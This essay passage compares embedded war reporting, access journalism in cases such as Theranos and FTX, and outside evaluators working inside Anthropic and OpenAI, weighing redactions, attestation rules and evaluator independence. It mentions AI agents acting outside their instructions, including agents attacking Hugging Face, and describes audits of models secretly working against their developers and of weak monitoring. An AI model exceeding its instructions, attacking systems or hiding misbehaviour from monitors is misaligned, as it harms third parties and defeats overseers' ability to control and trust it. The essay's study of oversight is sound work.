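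Both studies used coders who worked in public affairs for the Department of Defense, which is an awkward weakness. Pfau and colleagues reply that any bias in favour of the military would have affected both groups of articles. That is only partly reassuring, because the coders also had to work out from each article whether its author was embedded. A coder who thought the embedding programme was a success could have given embedded reporters' articles higher scores without noticing.

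The first study also appears to mix the three wars in its main comparison, which covers the tone of 271 articles, only 120 of them from Iraq. Mixing them probably exaggerates or hides some of the effect, but it cannot explain all of it, because average tone differed by at most 0.4 points between the wars and by 0.85 between embedded and other reporters. The second study avoids this problem, but it included only 50 embedded articles.

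The difference is smaller on television. Sean Aday, Steven Livingston and Maeve Hebert coded the tone of 1,820 stories on five American networks and Al Jazeera for *Embedding the Truth* (2005). Most stories were neutral, with Fox News the main exception. According to *Contexts*, 9% of embedded reporters took a supportive tone, compared with 5.6% of those working independently. Some of that gap could reflect differences between the networks, if some relied more on embedded reporters. Aday and his colleagues also found that the American networks' coverage as a whole showed little bloodshed or dissent. Neutral stories can therefore still leave viewers with a very partial picture of a war.

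### A narrower range of sources and subjects

Lindner's own study measured that kind of partiality. He and two assistants took up to five articles by each English-language print reporter in Iraq during the first six weeks of the war, 742 articles by 156 reporters in all. They coded the articles by subject, not tone, recording whether each covered any of five aspects of the war for soldiers, such as combat, and any of five for Iraqi civilians, such as damage to property.

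Embedded reporters used a soldier as a source in 93% of their articles, more than twice as often as independent reporters did. They covered combat and troop movements in about half their articles, contrary to the common complaint that they wrote only fluff about homesick soldiers. At least 2,100 civilians died in the six weeks these articles covered, but only 12% of embedded reporters' articles mentioned civilian deaths, compared with 30% of those by independent reporters and half of those by reporters in Baghdad.

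Independent reporters had the widest view. They covered combat nearly as often as embedded reporters did, and used an Iraqi source in almost three-quarters of their articles. Reporters in Baghdad had about as narrow a view as the embedded reporters, but from the civilian side. Saddam Hussein's government also assigned official minders to many of them until it fell.

The main weakness is that nobody assigned reporters to these groups at random. A newspaper that paid for a car and guards probably already wanted stories about civilians, and some of the difference must come from such editorial choices. Lindner's method also records what an article mentions but not whether it is accurate. However, it requires much less judgement than a seven-point scale for tone, because the coder only checks whether an article mentions something, such as a civilian death.

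The narrow view dominated what the public read. Embedded reporters made up 64% of the print journalists in Iraq and wrote 71% of the front-page articles in the sample. Television had a similar pattern, although the evidence lacks a comparison group. In a 2003 study of embedded television reports, the Pew Research Center found that viewers heard only from reporters in eight out of ten stories. Only 6% were mainly about non-military topics, including civilians and humanitarian aid.

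### Which effect matters more for safety culture

A narrow range of sources is a more serious problem than a flattering tone when judging an organisation's safety culture. Readers who suspect that a reporter liked the hosts can ignore the flattering adjectives, but they cannot correct for a dispute or an accident that the article never mentions, because they don't know it happened.

The people most likely to be missing from a reporter's interviews at an AI lab are a tester whose result a manager overruled, a contractor who reads disturbing transcripts all day, and someone who resigned the month before, because a press officer is unlikely to introduce them. A dry, careful article based on ten interviews that the company arranged could therefore mislead readers more than an admiring one that also quotes two former employees. Before considering an article's tone, a reader could count the sources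 that the company did not choose.

The two effects overlap, though. A reporter who likes an executive or fears losing access may leave out something they know.

### Favours and punishments in business reporting

*Avoiding Bad Press* (Westphal and Deephouse, 2011) surveyed chief executives and journalists about how they treat each other. It found that chief executives whose companies had reported low earnings tended to ingratiate themselves with journalists, who then wrote more positively about the company. Talking Biz News quotes its finding that these journalists became "more reluctant to include highly negative performance information".

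Chief executives also punished critical coverage by limiting or ending contact with the journalist, which deterred other journalists from writing negative reports about the company. OpenAI's three-year refusal to speak to Hao is an example of this punishment, although nobody has shown that it deterred anyone else. Such refusals are fairly common in other industries. Poynter (2022) describes how Virginia's largest electricity company declined to talk to The Virginian-Pilot, which it accused of biased and unfair coverage.

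*Persona Non Grata* (Shani and Westphal, 2016) reports that when a journalist wrote negatively about one company's leadership, chief executives of other companies also punished the journalist by distancing themselves. They were especially likely to do so if they were friends with the criticised executive, resembled him or her in age or background, or identified strongly with other corporate leaders. This distancing strongly influenced how the journalist later wrote about every company he or she covered, and the size of the effect depended on the journalist's career stage.

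That could be a serious problem for reporters who cover AI, since there are only a few frontier labs and many of their leaders have worked together. But several of those leaders are bitter rivals and might gladly help a reporter who has just embarrassed a competitor.

Executives can also help one another by praising each other to journalists. *Helping Other CEOs Avoid Bad Press* (Westphal, Park and colleagues, 2012) studied this practice using data on large and mid-sized American companies from 1999 to 2007. The head of a food company told the researchers that a retailer's chief executive, speaking to a reporter, had blamed the food company's poor earnings on difficult industry conditions. When the retailer had poor earnings a little over a year later, the food executive did the same for the retailer. The researchers argue that such praise works better than self-praise because it seems disinterested.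 A journalist who rings a second executive to check the first one's story may therefore get confirmation that is less independent than it appears.

These three studies rely heavily on surveys, so their results depend on people accurately reporting favours and snubs, some of which may embarrass them. They are also about how companies explain their strategy and earnings, and journalists might be less forgiving about danger to the public.

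### Two newspapers and the same merger

In *News Bias in Financial Journalists' Social Networks* (2024), Guosong Xu compared published articles instead of surveying journalists. He collected 1,302 articles about 651 mergers from 1997 to 2016 that both The Wall Street Journal and the Financial Times had covered. He assumed that reporters had a working relationship with the bidding company if they had written about it at least twice in the previous year. He then counted the negative words in each article, using a standard financial dictionary.

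Reporters with a working relationship used about 37% fewer negative words than the other newspaper's reporter covering the same merger. They were also more likely to quote the chief executive, and used vaguer language and fewer numbers.

Xu used share prices to test whether reporters who know a company well write more favourably because they understand it better. The buyer's shares rose more when a connected journalist covered the deal, but the advantage had disappeared after 40 trading days. If the warmer articles had contained better information, the gain should have lasted.

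Companies and reporters choose each other, so some of the difference could come from whatever brought them together. To address this, Xu looked at cases in which a connected reporter had changed jobs shortly before a merger, leaving the company without its usual contact. The estimated effect fell to between about one-third and two-thirds of its original size, based on only 320 articles. This suggests that the bias is real but that 37% is probably too high. The measure of a relationship is also crude, since a reporter could write about a company twice and still be on bad terms with it.

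Connected journalists were also 17% more likely than others to later work for companies in the industry they had covered. Xu doesn't show that the hope of a job influenced their articles, but editors at publications that cover AI might want to know about the pattern.

Knowing an industry well does help reporters. In *The Hidden Face of the Media*, Li (2015) found that experienced, reputable financial journalists provided better information than others, but only while they remained independent.

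### Theranos

In June 2014 Fortune put Elizabeth Holmes on its cover. Her company, Theranos, said it could run a wide range of medical tests on a few drops of blood from a finger. Roger Parloff, the magazine's legal correspondent, had interviewed Holmes at length and heard high praise for her from members of her board, which included two former US secretaries of state. He wrote that Theranos offered more than 200 tests without a syringe. The article made Holmes famous, and Theranos used it to impress investors.

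John Carreyrou of The Wall Street Journal began in early 2015 with a tip from a pathologist who wrote a blog. The pathologist had become suspicious after reading a profile of Holmes in The New Yorker. Its writer had also had access to her but called her explanation of the technology "comically vague". Carreyrou found former employees, including a former laboratory director. He had his blood tested by Theranos and by a conventional laboratory, and the results disagreed. Holmes refused to give him an interview, and the company's lawyers threatened his sources.

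His first article, published in October 2015, reported that Theranos's own device had handled only a small fraction of the company's tests at the end of 2014, about 15 according to one former senior employee. The company ran the rest on ordinary machines from other manufacturers. Inspectors later found problems in its California laboratory that put patients in immediate jeopardy. In 2022 a jury convicted Holmes of defrauding investors.

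Parloff published his own account, *How Theranos Misled Me*, in December 2015. He believed that the company had misled him intentionally, but he also blamed himself for not pressing hard enough when he kept getting opaque answers about the tests.

His article was admiring, but a less admiring one based on the same sources would have contained the same false claim. Holmes's directors had no way of checking the technology from the boardroom. Carreyrou found out because he talked to people who had worked in the laboratory. His newspaper also had a much larger conflict of interest than a friendly interview creates. Rupert Murdoch, who controlled the Journal's parent company, had invested about $125 million in Theranos, but he refused when Holmes asked him to intervene.

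### FTX

Michael Lewis had far better access to Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, than Parloff had to Holmes. They met in late 2021, and Lewis spent much of the following year around him, including in the Bahamas, where FTX was based. Lewis was still following him when FTX collapsed in November 2022 with about $8 billion of customers' money missing. His book, *Going Infinite*, came out in October 2023, on the day Bankman-Fried's fraud trial began.

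Lewis saw things that should have alarmed anyone interested in how FTX controlled its risks. The company had no chief financial officer, and Bankman-Fried regarded the belief that it needed one as a kind of religion. He told Lewis that FTX had a three-person board mainly because outsiders became suspicious without one, and he could not remember who the other two members were. Few visitors with less time would have heard him admit this.

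Many reviewers thought that Lewis liked his subject too much. They objected that he blamed the missing money largely on muddle, gave little attention to the customers who had lost it, and was harsher about the lawyer handling the bankruptcy than about Bankman-Fried. Lewis strengthened that impression when he told the television programme 60 Minutes that FTX had been "a great real business" until customers rushed to withdraw their money. At Bankman-Fried's trial, three of his closest colleagues testified that he had directed them to commit crimes. The jury convicted him on all seven counts, and the judge sentenced him to 25 years in prison.

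Lewis described the book as a letter to the jury. He said the lawyers on each side would tell their own story, and he thought his was better than either. He continued to defend his portrait after the conviction. The money later recovered for FTX's customers would be a weak defence of it. The bankruptcy managers recovered enough to repay customers what their accounts had been worth in November 2022, partly by selling FTX's shares in Anthropic, but the judge said that a thief who gambles stolen money in Las Vegas and wins doesn't deserve a shorter sentence for paying it back.

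But Lewis's better defence is that his book includes the damaging details. A reader who thinks he is too fond of Bankman-Fried can still learn from it that FTX had no chief financial officer.

Lewis did not find the hole in the accounts, and he could not have seen it by watching Bankman-Fried play video games during meetings. The public learned of the trouble from CoinDesk, a news website that obtained a balance sheet for Bankman-Fried's trading firm. It showed that much of the firm's wealth consisted of a token that FTX had created. FTX filed for bankruptcy nine days later.

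People remember Theranos and FTX because both turned out to be frauds, so the two cases show how access can fail but not how often it does. Studies that look only at accidents have the same limitation.

### What reporters with access can see

The strongest argument for embedding is that it lets reporters describe events that nobody else could. On 31 March 2003, American soldiers fired on a vehicle full of civilians at a checkpoint near Najaf in Iraq. The Pentagon said that the soldiers had fired warning shots and that seven people had died. William Branigin of The Washington Post, who was embedded with the unit, reported that ten people had died, five of them young children. He also reported hearing the captain shout at his men that they had killed a family because they had not fired a warning shot soon enough.

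Branigin depended on these soldiers for his safety, and he published the story anyway. He also had the captain's immediate reaction, a kind of evidence that former employees and leaked documents rarely provide. The reaction suggests that the captain took the rule about warning shots seriously even though his men had failed to follow it in time, and an observer of safety culture would want to know both.

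Being able to reach the scene can help reporters even without a formal arrangement. In Nieman Reports' *Eroding Freedoms*, a reporter recalls that when American troops in Iraq shot at speeding cars, journalists could go there and question witnesses instead of relying on the military's account. The witnesses often contradicted one another, and some had made up their stories entirely.

Readers may also trust embedded reporters more. Coders in the study by Haigh and colleagues rated embedded articles more authoritative than others, averaging 5.24 out of 7 compared with 4.76. A confident voice is reasonable for an event the reporter saw, such as the checkpoint shooting, but risky when the reporter is repeating what the hosts said about events elsewhere, as Parloff did with the blood tests.

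In 2010 General Stanley McChrystal, the American commander in Afghanistan, let Michael Hastings travel with him for a profile in Rolling Stone. Hastings quoted the general and his aides mocking senior members of the government, and President Obama accepted McChrystal's resignation within days. Some journalists who regularly covered the military criticised Hastings for printing remarks that they would have treated as private. As a freelance writer, he depended less than they did on future access to the general's staff.

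## Embedded evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI

Hastings was free to anger the general's staff because he did not need to see them again. An evaluator who works inside an AI lab has to keep working with it, and usually agrees in advance on what the lab may remove from the published report. In return, the evaluator can read internal documents that a press officer would not show a journalist.

METR has reviewed Anthropic's safety claims several times since 2025, and in autumn 2026 both Anthropic and OpenAI announced that outside evaluators would work inside their companies. These assessments mostly concern the risk from AI models rather than safety culture. But some compare what a company told the public with what it wrote for its staff, which no visiting reporter has been able to do.

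### What METR learned from documents

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) examines Anthropic's argument that its Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 models were very unlikely to commit sabotage that contributed to a catastrophe. Anthropic gave the evaluators its full report, a draft critique by an internal team that stress-tests such arguments, and samples of data from earlier tests. It also answered their questions in writing and in interviews.

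METR also asked Anthropic to confirm a list of assumptions the argument depended on, but could not publish the answers. Another question, the closest METR came to asking about safety culture, was whether any employee had blown the whistle about the report or the work behind it. However, a company can report only the complaints it knows about, and staff who expect retaliation may not make any.

METR agreed that the risk was low. It thought Anthropic had good reasons for its fairly small cuts to the public version, which were mostly technical details of how it trains models. When METR asked for a summary of some important missing information, Anthropic added one.

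The best evidence about Anthropic as an organisation is in a footnote to METR's review. METR notes there that an earlier draft listed 6 significant problems and 17 minor ones, and that Anthropic had since dealt with many of them. The published review lists 3 and 9. A lab might make such fixes because it takes criticism seriously, or mainly because it wants a good review. Without the footnote, readers would have underestimated how much outsiders had to correct.

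In May 2026, METR published its original review of the part of Anthropic's February risk report about AI automating research, alongside an updated review. Anthropic planned to revise the report in response to METR's review. METR recommended that readers use the original, in which it found that Anthropic's evidence did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk was very low (METR, 2026). METR still accepted the conclusion because of other evidence that had appeared since the model's release.

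Anthropic based part of its case on a survey of how its staff used the model. METR objected to the small sample and the survey's framing, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". The miscount was probably a slip, but the survey supported a reassuring conclusion, and nobody at Anthropic seems to have checked it carefully enough before publication.

### The promises of September 2026

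Every week or two from late August 2026, the press reported new cases of AI agents acting outside their instructions. In one, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. In September Amodei published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, that committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators ongoing access like that of its employees. In the passage SE Gyges quotes, he wrote that the evaluators would verify whether the company kept to its safety practices and commitments, report incidents, and help assess both its finished models and how it trained them.

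Altman promised on 12 September that OpenAI would do the same (Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*). Both companies also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which is a weaker commitment. Its signatories pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators, which a company could do without embedding them.

In Amodei's version, evaluators would verify that a company keeps its commitments as well as test its models. To verify commitments, they have to compare the company's espoused values with its practised ones, which is much of what an ethnographer of safety culture would do.

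### What Anthropic agreed to

Anthropic announced its terms on 15 October. *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026) is the fullest account outside the company's own post. The six METR employees can use roughly the same internal tools as the company's own risk-assessment teams. Anthropic encouraged its staff to share information with them as they would with colleagues working on the same risks.

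METR can publish its own assessments of Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices. Anthropic cannot veto them and can redact only information in narrow categories that the agreement defines in advance. Anthropic's examples were customer data, legally privileged information and details of model architecture. METR can also say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it does not reveal the redacted material.

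That last right is valuable because it discourages Anthropic from redacting too much. If METR announced that the company had removed something merely embarrassing, that could do more damage than the removed text would have. The right is a deterrent only if METR is willing to object publicly while its staff still work in Anthropic's offices.

Anthropic also set rules on independence, writing that evaluators should not hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. The ban on equity is clear, but operational independence is harder to define for people who use the company's laptops, models and meeting rooms. Accenture, which Anthropic pays, may still meet the financial condition because it has so many other clients. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio, another outside evaluator, and was in early talks with Hugging Face. According to EconoTimes, Hugging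 Face's policy chief, Irene Solaiman, said evaluators need expertise and repeatable tests as well as access.

### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

The most detailed assessment so far began two months before that announcement. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, tried to determine how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. If AI speeds up AI research, a lab's models could improve faster than its safety work.

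METR's staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, doing the work of about two and a half full-time employees, according to *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (Bot Mutiny, 2026). They held about fifteen interviews and analysed internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes METR as calling its access unprecedented and saying that it included the company's forecasts for a future model. But Anthropic could turn down individual requests. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) notes that the evaluators worked from records and interviews and did not ask to try the unreleased models themselves.

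Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised by a figure as low as 1.3 or as high as 3. The estimate was based partly on a combined score from many benchmarks, which had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. The 95% confidence interval ran from 1.5 to 2.8, and other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration.

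The internal data mattered because Anthropic's staff use some models that the public never sees. METR could place these on the same timeline as the released models by using the date each became available to most employees. Mowshowitz points out that someone who looked only at public models could still argue that progress had jumped once and then returned to its old pace. That argument is hard to sustain when the internal models are included. These dates would also help an observer of safety culture, because a lab has to decide whether a model is safe enough for its own staff long before any launch.

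In interviews, Anthropic's staff disagreed about why their work had sped up. One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each took a day or two to set up, whereas AI now let them try many more. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. These answers suggest that nobody had coached the interviewees to give a single account, though they had little at stake in the question.

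METR also looked at informal Slack polls, which staff answered by adding an emoji to a message. In October, staff estimated on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence. Brinsa adds that an individual's speed differs from a company's, because an experiment that takes an afternoon to set up may still have to wait for computing power and may still fail. A similar poll on whether safety testing was keeping up would need the same caution, particularly because colleagues can see each other's emojis.

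METR's eleven-week visit was long by reporters' standards, but it amounted to only about half a year of one person's work. Samir Passi recorded more than three times as many interviews at DeepNetwork. METR asked mainly about the speed of research, so its assessment contains little about what happens when a safety tester and a product manager disagree.

### Two versions of the same report

METR's most useful evidence about Anthropic as an organisation came from reading the private and public versions of the same document. In August 2026 Anthropic published a risk report with a section on AI that speeds up research. The company said there that AI was making its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of ...".

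The figure of 2 matters because Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for dramatic acceleration. According to Cotra's *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Anthropic meets this threshold when it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest rate it had sustained before AI contributed much, and AI is plausibly the cause. Readers of the public report would therefore have concluded that Anthropic was below the threshold.

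The private version, which METR received, was much less definite. Its central estimate was just under 2. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but also wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the private report that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

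The public sentence was literally true, but 1.97 is only 1.5% below 2, and nobody can measure the pace of AI research that precisely. Anthropic's estimate could have been on either side of a safety threshold, yet it said it had not reached the threshold and left out its own doubt.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day as the longer assessment, concluded that Anthropic's report understated the acceleration. METR agreed that the models Anthropic had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

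Latour and Woolgar described this kind of change, in which a qualified claim loses its qualifications on the way to publication. METR had both versions, so it could identify exactly what had disappeared, but it could not tell readers who had removed the doubt or whether anyone at Anthropic had objected. A writer may have wanted to keep the sentence simple, or a manager may have wanted to stay under the threshold, and these would have very different implications for the company's safety culture. An evaluator with access to the drafts and the comments on them might be able to find out which it was.

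Anthropic's public position then changed quickly. In early November, it said in its share prospectus that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but had not seen the unredacted assessment, argued on 6 November that Anthropic had already met it. In an amended filing on 10 November, Anthropic accepted that it had, citing what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed in current ones. METR's reports may have contributed to the change, but Anthropic was also about to sell shares to the public and had legal reasons to be careful with its wording.

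A second comparison concerned the same August report. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, examined Anthropic's claim that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by pursuing aims their developers did not intend. This METR review, published on 20 October, was much less extensive. The reviewers read only Anthropic's internal version of the report, and had agreed to older terms that let the company veto publication or redact anything. Anthropic did neither, and the reviewers made only minor changes after hearing its comments.

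The reviewers' best guess was that the risk had been low in July, mainly because the models were not capable enough to do great harm rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples in the internal version that Anthropic had withheld from the public led the reviewers to think that its monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

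It counts in Anthropic's favour that somebody there had written those examples down and that the company gave them to outsiders who were likely to criticise it. A lab whose staff hid monitoring failures from their managers would have had no such examples to withhold. But anyone who relied on the public report would have thought too highly of the monitoring, and may have had no way to suspect it.

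In both comparisons, the public version made Anthropic look better than the private one did. METR had found no such problem with the much smaller cuts to the 2025 report. Two cases from one document don't establish a habit, but they are a good reason to read a reassuring sentence in Anthropic's next public report as the favourable end of what its staff believe.

### Evidence that readers could not see

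METR's November assessment also had large gaps. Anthropic let the evaluators publish their main conclusions about risk but redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers speed up. METR listed the kinds of important evidence it could and could not discuss, but found some of the redactions hard to describe without revealing the redacted content.

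The missing material included an analysis of bottlenecks that might stop research from accelerating further. METR said it had seen no strong ones, but readers could not check its reasoning. METR acknowledged that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal". It added that much of the hidden evidence was open to several interpretations, and that Anthropic's own researchers were unsure how to put it together. A different team given the same files might therefore have reached another conclusion.

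Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its safety policy, agreed with many of METR's findings. He admitted that the redactions made them harder to check, but argued that the redacted details were commercially sensitive. This is plausible, since a rival would pay a great deal to know how Anthropic trains its models, but outsiders cannot tell whether it was true of every redaction.

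For the November assessment, Anthropic could redact any non-public information, whereas the terms it had announced in October limited redaction to a few narrow categories. The assessment was already well under way by 15 October, so it is not a fair test of the new terms. The redaction statement at the start of METR's next report will show whether Anthropic applies the narrower rule when an evaluator finds something the company would prefer to keep private.

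Giving evaluators more access has not always let the public see more evidence. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* described a month-long pilot in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each let METR use their most capable internal models. With a few exceptions noted in the text, the companies redacted nothing important to METR's conclusions. In another review that spring, METR (2026) checked the reasons given for five redactions. It found that one passage labelled as intellectual property contained none, though it was commercially sensitive. It also judged that the public would not have learned much more about the risk from the five passages.

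By November METR had seen far more sensitive material, and Anthropic redacted far more of it. The greater access probably improved the evaluators' conclusions, but the redactions meant readers had to take more of them on trust. Redaction might be less of a problem for evidence about safety culture. An account of who postponed a test, and why, would rarely help a competitor build a better model, so a company would struggle to justify redacting it on competitive grounds.

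### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on 16 November. It offered them some of the resources its own researchers use, including source code, training data, monitoring systems and checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved during training. All four would work on alignment and safeguards for models during training and internal use, but each had its own task:

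- Apollo Research will put six people inside OpenAI for four months to study whether models could secretly work against their developers. It will examine whether training rewarded such behaviour, whether tough tests bring it out, whether models have tried it during internal use, and whether OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it.
- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for good results. It can set its own priorities within that run. OpenAI has also provisionally agreed to a second METR assessment, of its monitoring.
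- Goodfire will study the internal workings of models to help find and fix problems in training. OpenAI's researchers are its main audience, though it will publish some findings.
- Transluce, which gets some of its donations from OpenAI employees, is the fourth.

Mowshowitz thought all four were good choices, though Goodfire's role looked to him like contract work. He also relayed a report by The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire had turned it down. The refusal suggests that Goodfire's founders value their independence, but they might still sell to OpenAI one day, which gives them a reason to stay on good terms with it.

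These tasks are about models, and none of them requires an assessor to find out who at OpenAI can stop a launch. Apollo may still learn something about this from the records of training interventions that OpenAI promised it, which should show what staff did when a model started to misbehave. If they usually changed the training, that would be better evidence of a sound safety culture than interviews about how much they care. Apollo would need to find out why if they mostly changed the test instead.

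### What Apollo can publish from a conversation

Apollo disclosed that, unusually, it cannot publish information from discussions with employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can tell readers so and explain how that limits its conclusions.

Suppose an engineer tells an Apollo researcher over lunch that her team cut a safety test from two weeks to three days because of a launch date. Apollo could ask for the test's records to confirm how long it lasted, but the records probably would not include the reason. To confirm the reason, Apollo would need a written message about the deadline or confirmation from OpenAI that the engineer was right. A second engineer's matching account might not help, because it would also come from a conversation with an employee.

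Such a rule is reasonable because employees can be mistaken, out of date or angry with their boss, and careful reporters also look for corroboration. The rule may do little harm for most of what Apollo is studying. Apollo can check logs or run its own tests to see whether a model tried to deceive its developers.

The rule does much more damage to evidence about safety culture. Records can show that a team skipped a test, but evaluators usually have to learn from people that they were afraid to object, or that everyone knew the manager would not listen. The rule lets written records through but tends to block what members know and nobody has written down. Even a remark that survives changes once OpenAI attests to it, because it becomes the company's own account of itself, which is close to an espoused value.

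Confidentiality is another problem. Ethnographers promise to protect the people who talk to them, as Passi did when he assured business staff that he would not pass on their criticism. If Apollo asked OpenAI to confirm something that only four people knew, the company could probably guess who had mentioned it. Employees who understand this may say nothing.

Apollo's right to report a refusal softens the rule. Readers would be interested to learn that OpenAI declined to attest to an employee's claim about the timing of a test, even without the details. The refusal would not prove the claim, since OpenAI might decline because the employee was wrong. Apollo could also publish how many attestations it requested, on which subjects, and how many OpenAI refused. A single refusal would be hard to interpret, but if OpenAI confirmed every favourable remark and rejected most of the unfavourable ones,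 readers might suspect that it was protecting its image.

| | METR at Anthropic, from October | Apollo at OpenAI, from November |
|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people, with a promise of ongoing access | Six people for four months |
| Subject | Risks, incidents and safety practices | Whether models could secretly work against their developers |
| Internal systems | Roughly those of Anthropic's own risk teams | Selected models, data and records |
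| Talking to staff | Anthropic encourages staff to share information | Staff whom OpenAI has approved; it must know before others have a substantive talk |
| Publication | No veto; redactions in narrow categories | OpenAI may request redaction of confidential information, but not because a finding is unfavourable |

### Whether OpenAI kept its promise

Several AI safety researchers thought OpenAI's programme fell far short of the access Altman had promised in September. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, said in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that the assessors had very narrow scopes, that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack.

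Under Apollo's terms, if an employee who is not on the approved list approaches the assessors, the assessors must inform OpenAI before any substantive conversation. The employees with the most worrying information may be the least willing to talk if OpenAI has to be told first. OpenAI told NPR that assessors can ask to speak to people who are not yet on the list. That helps when Apollo already knows whom it needs to speak to, but not when an employee it doesn't know has noticed something it hasn't thought to ask about. Von Arx similarly said that employees help outsiders find their blind spots.

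Without access to Slack, the assessors will also miss the everyday messages in which people raise doubts, make jokes and gradually persuade each other. Reviewers of the Columbia disaster needed that kind of record to see how NASA's staff had come to accept the foam strikes. Official documents can't fully replace these messages, though many would be trivial and employees might write more guardedly if they knew outsiders were reading them.

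OpenAI said in its defence that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work on outside assurance, stressed that the assessors would get deep access to some of the company's most sensitive tools and models. Such access matters more than informal conversations with staff for finding out whether a model is deceptive.

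OpenAI also has to think about theft. An August entry in METR's *Updates* describes two security incidents at METR earlier in 2026. Attackers stole a key for using public models and later probed METR's publicly accessible systems. METR believes they reached nothing sensitive. A lab could reasonably want to know more about an evaluator's security before giving the evaluator access to the lab's entire internal messaging system.

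Even so, the November terms fall short of an employee's access, which Altman had promised without the qualifications. Mowshowitz welcomed the voluntary programme but noticed that OpenAI presented it as fulfilling the White House accord and did not mention Altman's pledge. Former OpenAI safety researchers were among those who found the conditions unacceptable. OpenAI probably did what it had committed to in the accord. Altman's more demanding pledge was only two months old at the time, and OpenAI could still meet it by widening access after the pilot. Apollo's four months end in March 2027.

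### The argument over METR's independence

METR now assesses both companies, so it matters a great deal whether it can criticise them freely. SE Gyges argued in September that it cannot. Besides the friendships and the shared research centre, he cited METR's size. METR had told the press that it employed about 35 people, and he thought only a fraction of them evaluated models, while Anthropic employed thousands. He doubted that a group that small could even record what Anthropic was doing, let alone check it.

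Gyges also argued that METR's finances are less separate from Anthropic's than they look. METR refuses cash from AI companies but accepts free tokens, the units in which the companies sell access to their models, and he reckoned these were worth millions of dollars. He traced $10 million of METR's recent funding to a RAND Corporation programme paid for by Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic organisation whose main funders are investors in Anthropic. Coefficient Giving's former chief executive, Holden Karnofsky, works at Anthropic and is married to Daniela Amodei. Gyges conceded that he could not prove anyone had intended the money for METR.

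METR is open about many of these ties, and it disclosed the friendships itself. On its website, it names OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon as partners in past pilots and says they have supplied access and tokens. Its policy is to reduce conflicts of interest where it can and disclose the rest in its reports. For the November assessment, METR used the tokens from Anthropic mostly to analyse data, so they served more as a working resource than as a fee. But its work would be much harder if a lab stopped providing them.

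Later findings weaken some of Gyges's argument. Within two months of his article, METR had reported that Anthropic understated how fast AI was accelerating its research and that the company's monitoring was weaker than it appeared publicly. An evaluator that mainly wanted to please its host would have been unlikely to publish either finding. According to Mowshowitz, METR's team had not expected to find a substantial acceleration, so they apparently changed their minds because of the data.

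However, in the reviews of October 2025 and of May, October and November 2026, METR criticised Anthropic's evidence or reasoning and then agreed that the risk was low. An honest reviewer would do this if the risk was low, but so might a reviewer who was comfortable correcting friends and reluctant to accuse them of endangering the public. We can't tell which explanation is right from the published reviews, because METR has not yet had to tell Anthropic that a model was too dangerous to use, which would test its independence far more than a dispute over whether 1.97 is less than 2.

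Gyges's argument about authority is stronger. Amodei had compared the evaluators to the supervisors who work inside large banks, but those supervisors have legal authority, while METR has only Anthropic's permission. If Anthropic declines a request for a document, METR can complain in public but cannot make the company hand it over, and hiring people with no friends in the industry would not change that.

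Congress could obtain the redacted evidence. Kelsey Piper proposed in The Argument that Congress should subpoena Anthropic, and Mowshowitz agreed that legislators should ask for METR's full report and everything else the company knows about the acceleration. Legislators could read the redacted material without publishing it, which would protect Anthropic's commercial secrets and let someone other than METR judge whether the evidence supports METR's conclusions.

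## Inspectors, bank examiners and auditors: how capture has been measured

Amodei's comparison between embedded evaluators and bank supervisors can be checked, because governments have kept inspectors inside banks and nuclear plants for decades. He promised the evaluators desks, access badges and freedom from editorial control. Ough (2026), in *Will the AI labs let inspectors in?*, describes their earlier access as "limited, precarious and often remote". Government inspectors have long had desks and badges, along with legal powers that no AI lab could grant, yet they have missed serious dangers and been lenient with the companies they inspected.

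### Resident inspectors at nuclear plants

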